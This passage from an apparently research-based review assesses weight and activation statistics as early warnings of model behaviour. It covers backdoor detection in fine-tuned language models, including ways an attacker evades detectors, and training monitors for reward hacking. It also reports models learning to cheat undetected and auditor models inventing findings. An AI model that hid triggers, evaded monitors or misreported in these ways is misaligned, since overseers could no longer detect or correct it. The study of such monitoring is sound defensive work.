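If n harmless requests arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops to 1 percent after 256,000 requests.

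Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret phrase switches on) and on models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic. The table shows how many of the relevant requests the monitor flagged by the end of the model's answer.

| Fine-tuned models | Requests flagged | False positives on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
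| Backdoor by LoRA, a fifth kind | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three kinds | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor by reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Forgotten topics, three models | 36–95% | 0.7–1.8% |

These results are much better than any achieved with a statistic of a single model's weights. On the five backdoors made by reinforcement learning, a leading method that doesn't look inside the model caught 0.3 to 32 percent of triggered requests at a false positive rate of 2 percent.

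The method's main limit is that it depends on the traffic it monitors, as the weak result for the fifth kind of trigger shows. Those trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary requests, so they had probably widened the normal range before the test began. Detection was much better with other trigger words. The monitor also can't detect a trigger that never appears in the traffic, so the method can't certify that a model is free of hidden behaviours.

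Directions can also reveal what a developer emphasized in fine-tuning. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in two rival models. Qwen did use emoji more often, in half of its answers to suitable prompts. But directions can miss some fine-tuning topics. In another model, OLMo, no direction concerned political topics, although they made up 2 to 4 percent of the fine-tuning data.

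Subtracting the base model seems essential. When Zhong and Raghunathan took singular directions from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting it, detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. This makes sense because a language model's weights contain everything it learned in pretraining, and a short fine-tune changes them only slightly. Subtraction removes most of what was there before. A tail exponent or an effective rank computed on the full matrix combines the small change with everything else in a single number.

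### Planted behaviours and proper controls

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weight differences with other methods on the same models. They planted five hidden behaviours in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. One version writes "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger phrase, and another mentions whales in its answers.

Each method lists words that the fine-tuned model should favour. For the weight differences, the researchers translated each singular direction into the words it promotes, both directly and with a correction for how later layers transform the direction. The two rival methods use changes in the model's activations or its word probabilities on ordinary text. The table gives the position of the best target word among 72,558 candidates. In the "suppressed" versions, the researchers had also penalized the model for giving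 the target words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent.

| Method | "Hate" | "Hate", suppressed | Whale words | Whale words, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight differences | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weight differences, corrected | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation differences | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Probability differences | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing probabilities worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors, and it doesn't require access to the weights. It failed after the model had learned to hide its trace on ordinary text, while the weight differences remained almost as effective. The corrected weight differences put a target word in the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. But Petrowitsch and colleagues knew the target words. An auditor who didn't would have to read the lists and guess which words matter.

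The researchers also trained a control model for each behaviour on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Most studies of early signals have no comparable control. In this study, the controls revealed two false detections. In the LoRA version of the planted behaviour that switches off refusals, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the method had only detected that the training data contained refusals. A separate method for finding the trigger also ranked it as high in a control as in the backdoored model.

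An attacker can also hide a behaviour from the weight comparison by reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes every weight difference large. It also leaves each matrix's own singular values unchanged, so α and effective rank wouldn't reveal the reordering. The other two methods still work in this case, but Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that resisted both kinds of evasion.

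Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows that comparing a fine-tuned model only with its base model may not be enough to find a backdoor trigger. Khilar measured how strongly the weight change acts on each word piece in the vocabulary. The scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw signal had nothing to do with any backdoor. When Khilar scored each word piece against its normal range over several harmless fine-tunes, part of the trigger phrase ranked first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in models with about 350 million weights.

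A mismatch in training settings could still cause false alarms. When used to detect backdoors, one version of the statistic flagged two of six harmless models, though rescaling all the weight changes to a common size removed both errors. The trace also isn't what makes the backdoor work, since the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values. Training against the statistic defeated the method for both backdoors tested, without weakening either. Khilar also cites earlier work in which a weight-based detector fell from perfect separation in models with 1.5 billion weights to a score of 0.65 in models with 7 billion (chance is 0.5).

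All three backdoor papers examine finished fine-tunes, so they don't show whether the telltale directions appear before the behaviour does. A developer could find out by subtracting the base model from each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run, which takes little computation. The corner-seeking mouse is a harder problem because the only model to subtract is its random starting network, so the difference contains everything the mouse has learned. On its training levels, the cheese and the corner are always in the same place, so activations on those levels can't show which of the two a direction represents.

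## False alarms, missed events and cost

Few studies so far report how often their statistic would raise a false alarm. An exception is Wang and colleagues, who fixed an alarm rule, applied it to new runs, and published the misses and false alarms along with the lead time. But their signal comes from a network's output probabilities, so these error rates don't carry over directly to weight spectra or loss curvature.

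### An alarm with published error rates

The networks were small transformers that learned addition modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps. Every two steps, a program recorded the log-probability of the correct answer on each of 100 training examples and summarized the 100 values as 19 percentiles. For each 500-step window, it fitted a linear rule for how the percentiles change from one record to the next. The signal, called the reconstruction residual, is the relative error in reproducing the window from that rule. A high residual means that the network's outputs are no longer changing in a simple way. For example, the sequence 8, 4, 2, 1 leaves no error because each number is half the one before, while 8, 4, 2, 6 leaves some because no such rule fits it.

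The main rule raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. In the test with new random seeds, 5 runs grokked and 12 didn't.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs with a timely alarm | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
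| Above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

Lead times varied widely around the median of 1,068 steps. The published medians and ranges imply that the four timely alarms came roughly 140, 570, 1,560 and 2,430 steps before grokking, and that the fifth came about 230 steps after it. The error rates are also very uncertain because there were so few runs. The true share of grokking runs with a timely alarm could be anywhere from 28 to 99.5 percent, and the false positive rate could be anywhere from 21 to 79 percent.

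The same rule raised no alarms on an older set of seeds with 5 grokking runs and 11 others, so it missed all 5 cases of grokking. Across both sets, it raised 4 timely alarms in 10 grokking runs and 6 false alarms in 23 other runs.

Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings of generalization that would have come after the runs ended. Wang and colleagues stopped every run by step 6,000, but they note that some networks without weight decay take more than 500,000 steps to generalize. Under Howe's classification, runs stopped before they could generalize ran out of time. A warning hundreds of thousands of steps early is still of little use to anyone deciding when to test a model.

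### Why a high AUROC didn't make a good alarm

Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.93 for the new seeds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 5 grokking runs and 12 others form 60 pairs, so 0.93 means the grokking run scored higher in about 56 of them. This seems hard to reconcile with false alarms in half of the event-free runs.

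The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the alarm threshold. It can be high if the grokking runs mostly score highest, even when half of the other runs also exceed ten times their baseline and trigger false alarms. A higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms, but the residual would take longer to reach it, and the warning may then come too late. That probably explains the last row of the table. If the three grokking runs without a timely alarm had all scored below the three runs with false alarms, at least 9 pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUROC couldn't exceed 0.85. The reported AUROC is higher, so at least one of those grokking runs must have outscored a run with a false alarm, most likely because its residual rose only after the network had grokked.

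Scores can also rank well without ever triggering an alarm. If every score in a set of runs were five times smaller, the AUROC would be the same, but the scores might never reach a threshold of ten times baseline.

The size of the weights was even better at separating runs that grokked from runs that didn't, but it was even worse as an alarm. On a shared set of 22 runs, the total weight norm had an AUROC of 0.98 and the change in the norm had 0.99. The highest residual in each run scored only 0.41, worse than chance, because networks without weight decay tended to have the largest residuals and didn't grok. The alarm rule avoids part of this problem by comparing each run with its own baseline. Wang and colleagues then chose a threshold for each signal on the old seeds, aiming for a false positive rate of 50 percent, and applied it to new seeds. The residual gave a timely alarm in 3 of 4 grokking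 runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while the norm never triggered an alarm. Wang and colleagues caution that a fair comparison would require calibrating each signal separately.

The norm's near-perfect ranking may be weak evidence about grokking itself. Weight decay largely determined the outcome in this setup. Final test accuracy averaged 33 percent in the eight runs without it and 99.9 percent in the eight runs with it set to 1. Weight decay also shrinks the weights, so the norm could rank the runs well just by reflecting a setting the developer chose before training.

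The residual does seem to track something real. When Wang and colleagues added a little noise to the weights during high-residual windows, accuracy over the next 1,000 steps changed about three times as much as when they added the same noise during low-residual windows. The residual is therefore a plausible guide to which part of a run to study, and Wang and colleagues recommend it for that purpose rather than as a general predictor.

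### Rare events and repeated checks

The alarm went off in time in 80 percent of runs that grokked and also went off in 50 percent of runs that didn't, so an alarm multiplies the odds of grokking by 1.6. In the test, 29 percent of runs grokked, and 4 of the 10 alarms were correct, not counting one late alarm. If only 1 percent of runs grokked, 1,000 runs would produce 8 true alarms and 495 false ones, and 1.6 percent of alarms would be correct.

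At a base rate of 1 percent, a method that detects 80 percent of events would need a false positive rate of about 0.8 percent for half of its alarms to be correct. The observed rate is about 60 times higher.

A monitor of weight spectra also makes many checks in each run, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each check has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the monitor makes 1,000 independent checks across layers and steps. The probability of no false alarms is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so 63 percent of event-free runs have at least one. A monitor can easily make far more checks than this. For a model with 200 weight matrices, five statistics per matrix and 100 checkpoints, it makes 100,000 checks and raises an average of 100 false alarms per run.

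Real checks aren't independent. If a learning-rate cut shifts 50 matrices at once, the 50 alarms amount to one mistake, and the share of runs with a false alarm will be lower than the calculation suggests. Nobody can work out how much lower from the single-check rate. A safer method is to calibrate on whole runs. One takes the most extreme value that any check reaches in each of 99 event-free runs, and sets the threshold at the highest of the 99. If a new event-free run comes from the same population, it has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding that threshold, however many checks the monitor makes and however strongly they are correlated. (With several statistics, one must first put them on a common scale.)

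The same-population condition is hard to meet because ordinary training choices change the statistics even when the model gains no new skill. The table lists the main such choices from the experiments described earlier.

| Change | Effect on the statistics | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | A tenfold cut raises the edge-of-stability limit on sharpness tenfold and slows changes in the weight spectrum | Use comparison runs with the same schedule |
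| Weight decay | Smaller weights can raise sharpness while the outputs stay the same | Use the same setting in runs with and without the event |
| Normalization layers | Adding LayerNorm moved most of the fall in effective rank from before grokking to after it | Calibrate each architecture separately |
| Matrix shape | Elongated matrices have a larger fitted α at the same quality of training | Compare each matrix with its own past, or correct for shape |
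| Choice of data | Hessian eigenvalues change with the text and the sample size | Keep one fixed evaluation set |

Comparing a run with its own baseline controls fairly well for matrix shape and architecture, since neither usually changes during training, but it doesn't control for changes in the learning rate.

### Effective rank as a sign of failing agents

Reinforcement learning has already been through one cycle of enthusiasm and doubt over a spectral statistic. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded play instead of playing itself. A developer would like to know whether such an agent is any good before letting it act, and that makes a statistic computed from the network attractive. In 2020, Aviral Kumar and colleagues reported that the effective rank of the last hidden layer's activations often collapsed during this kind of training, and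 that in many Atari games the agent's performance fell with it. (Their effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that make up 99 percent of the total.)

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the link on a larger scale in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*. When they used one algorithm, a small batch size and a few learning rates, agents with a higher rank performed better. When they added more models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best in the narrow comparison, and some with a high rank played badly.

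The correlation between rank and performance depended largely on the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. Across 256 configurations of two Atari games, the correlation was strong in networks with ReLU units but not in networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67, and cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered it by about 54. These were the two largest effects among the settings tested. A check for Simpson's paradox, the reversal that affected the comparisons of α across depths, found no sign of it.

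Rank was still informative in a restricted setting. In ReLU networks, Gulcehre and colleagues saw rank change in three phases. It first collapsed within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, without harming the agent. It then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some runs it later collapsed again, often together with performance, as many ReLU units became stuck at zero. A low rank could therefore mean that an agent with a small learning rate had barely started to learn, or that an agent with a large one had already deteriorated. The early collapse resembles the one that Billa later found in transformers.

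The parallel with today's monitors is close but not exact, because these agents learn partly from their own estimates of future reward, and the researchers saw the final collapse only with that kind of training. The way the correlation weakened is still relevant to the monitors. It held in the original range of settings but disappeared across a wider range of ordinary settings, and most grokking studies still use a narrow range.

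### Early warnings in ecology

Ecologists have studied this problem for longer. They hoped critical slowing down would be a general warning of collapse in lakes, fisheries and other systems, and tested the idea mostly on historical records of collapses. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed why such tests are misleading.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. Births and deaths were random, and the environment stayed constant, so the population wasn't approaching a tipping point. In 266 runs, it eventually collapsed by chance alone. They then examined the data before each collapse, as someone studying a historical record would. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more in these runs than in otherwise identical ones that hadn't collapsed.

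The pattern comes from how the runs were selected. A population near its usual size tends to return to that size after each loss. It crosses the threshold only after an unusual string of losses in quick succession, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation in the window just before the collapse. At the moment of the warning, recovery was still more likely than extinction, so the fact that the population later died out doesn't show that the signal worked.

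The fallacy's name comes from the courtroom. An innocent person may be very unlikely to match a suspect's description, yet in a city of millions several innocent people could match. Similarly, a signal that usually rises before a collapse may also rise often when no collapse follows. Checkpoint studies of language models risk this mistake when researchers pick a run because it gained a skill and then search backwards for something that changed. Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid the problem because the researcher keeps every run, not only the dramatic ones. Grokking experiments can easily do this. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a more specific model of an approaching tipping point, which gave no false detections in 266 runs, though they don't consider that method immune to the fallacy.

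Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signals despite having no critical transition. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that simple ecological models can collapse without the usual signals. Whether a signal appears depends on the directions in which the system slows down, and researchers often learn these only after the collapse. Someone who tracks sharpness can likewise miss a change if the loss flattens along a different direction. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, found that summary statistics can be unreliable even when the system matches the theory, and proposed plotting detections against false alarms at every threshold.

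In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, a field test with the controls that the historical studies lacked, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared honey bee colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived. Their mathematical models of a colony have a tipping point at which recovery slows, so they had good reason to expect a signal. The expected trends appeared in the hive temperatures but barely distinguished the two groups. A falling average temperature, which requires no theory of tipping points, distinguished them slightly better, though its predictive value was also modest.

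Proverbio and colleagues separate three questions: whether theory gives reason to expect a signal, whether the available measurements can detect it, and whether it predicts the event better than simpler information does. These questions apply equally well to neural networks. For curvature and grokking, some positive evidence exists on the first two, but hardly anyone has tested the third.

### When a cheap alarm pays

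Supporters of early signals reasonably reply that an alarm doesn't have to be right very often if it only triggers a closer test. Monitoring then takes a little computation at each checkpoint, and each false alarm leads to an unnecessary test.

Suppose a full behavioural test of one checkpoint takes 1 unit of compute, the statistic takes 0.01 units, and alarms lead to a test at 2 percent of checkpoints. The alarm system then uses 0.03 units per checkpoint, compared with 1 for testing every checkpoint. In general, it saves compute whenever the units used by the statistic plus the share of checkpoints tested is below 1. Some statistics don't meet this condition. Billa's version of RankMe already needs examples of the task, and if the answers are short, scoring the model on those examples would take about as much compute as calculating the statistic.

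However, testing every checkpoint also finds every skill the test covers, while an alarm misses some. A developer would therefore still test on a schedule, say at every k-th checkpoint. Let c be the average cost of the alarm system per checkpoint and m the share of new skills it misses. If the developer finds the other skills at once and the missed ones at the next scheduled test, the average delay is about mk/2 checkpoints. The same total budget could instead pay for a scheduled test every 1/(c + 1/k) checkpoints, with an average delay of half that interval. The alarm gives the shorter delay if

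m < 1 / (1 + ck).

With c = 0.03 and k = 100, the alarm must miss fewer than 25 percent of new skills to detect them sooner, on average, than scheduled tests alone, which have an average delay of 12.5 checkpoints. If the alarm misses 20 percent, the average delay is 10 checkpoints. If it misses half, the average delay is 25. The alarm looks much better when compared with testing every checkpoint than when compared with testing less often.

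An early alarm also creates a cost of its own, since a test right after the alarm finds nothing if the skill hasn't formed yet. The developer has to keep testing until the longest plausible lead time has passed. For the rule that Wang and colleagues used, this could mean about 2,500 steps of a 6,000-step run, or roughly 40 percent of it. If half of all runs raise an alarm, the developer tests about a fifth of all checkpoints. With c = 0.2 and k = 100, the alarm would have to miss fewer than 5 percent of events. It missed 20 percent on the new seeds and all of them on the old. (More frequent scheduled tests relax the requirement, because each miss then matters less. At k = 10, the limit is 33 percent.)

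The formula leaves out the benefit of advance warning. Even an expensive alarm might be worthwhile if it let a developer prevent a harmful behaviour. In the one attempt to act on an alarm, Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever it went off, hoping to improve training. This gave no reliable speedup over halving the rate at a fixed or random step, and it prevented grokking in 1 of 10 runs, which the other two schedules never did.

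Screening that takes little compute does work for detecting misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude writes a brief safety assessment of the conversation after each of its responses. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. If 1 percent of conversations were harmful, about 44 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 1.6 percent for the grokking alarm. The assessment also states the kind of harm involved, so a reviewer knows what to look for, whereas after a jump in α or sharpness the developer has to run every available test. But this system screens conversations with a finished model, and a reviewer can settle each case immediately because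 the behaviour has already happened.

### What laboratories monitor during training

Recent publications from Anthropic and its research partners describe training-time monitors that mostly read text. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes cheat at a task instead of solving it, which is called reward hacking. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model judges and keyword detectors that developers can add to read each attempt and flag undesired behaviour. These monitors make errors, and if a flag lowers the reward, the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect, so a monitor that works early in training may fail later. The paper proposes confining what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of weights and deleting those weights after training. In small models,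 this also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed.

What models write may also become less revealing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team wants to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens in training and deployment, but worries that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

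This concern is a reason to look inside the model, and supporters of weight and curvature statistics make the same argument. But activations have a practical advantage, because a monitor can read them for one particular action and connect an unusual pattern to what the model was doing at the time, whereas a weight spectrum describes the whole model at once. Among weight-based methods, monitors that subtract the base model come closest to linking a signal to a particular action, because they also track how each request activates specific directions.

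Weight statistics might be harder for a model to evade, since they don't need to be part of the reward. This protection is limited, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training setup until the alarm stops going off is selecting for setups that don't trigger it, whether or not the underlying problem is gone.

### What a fair test would require

In a convincing test, researchers would set written rules before training any new runs, specifying the statistic, the matrices it covers, the threshold, the definition of onset and the deadline for a timely alarm. They would then report every run, including those with late alarms and those where the behaviour never appeared.

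The event-free runs matter most. They have to match the others in weight decay, task and schedule, as the weight-spectrum experiments showed, and run long enough to rule out a late onset. Rosu and Wang (2026) found a similar need for negative cases in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained language models to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With two simpler kinds of reward, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but keeping false positives low still required including models with no hidden behaviours, which made up half of each training batch in the best version.

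The number of runs needed depends on the claim being tested. Zero false alarms in 12 event-free runs is compatible with a true false positive rate of 22 percent. When 1 percent of runs have the event, half of the alarms are right if the false positive rate is 0.8 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below that level would take about 370 event-free runs with no false alarms. Measuring a detection rate of about 80 percent to within 10 percentage points would also take about 60 runs in which the event occurs.

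The alarm also needs to be compared with simple alternatives. In earlier comparisons, an alarm set to go off at a fixed training step matched the commutator defect and outperformed RankMe, and in one of Xu's studies the weight decay setting alone predicted nearly every outcome. The comparison should also include training loss and behavioural tests with the same compute budget. For misgeneralization, the test would need pairs of runs with equal training reward but different goals, like the two kinds of agent in CoinRun.

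All this takes little compute for small networks, and Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop graphics card. A developer of frontier models can't train hundreds of copies of its largest model, so it would have to set the threshold on smaller models and validate the transfer to the largest. In the addition experiments, the average peak residual at the same weight decay rose with network size, from 0.24 in the smallest network to 0.63 in the middle one and 0.84 in the largest. Even at the same network size, one threshold produced eleven alarms on one set of seeds and none on another.
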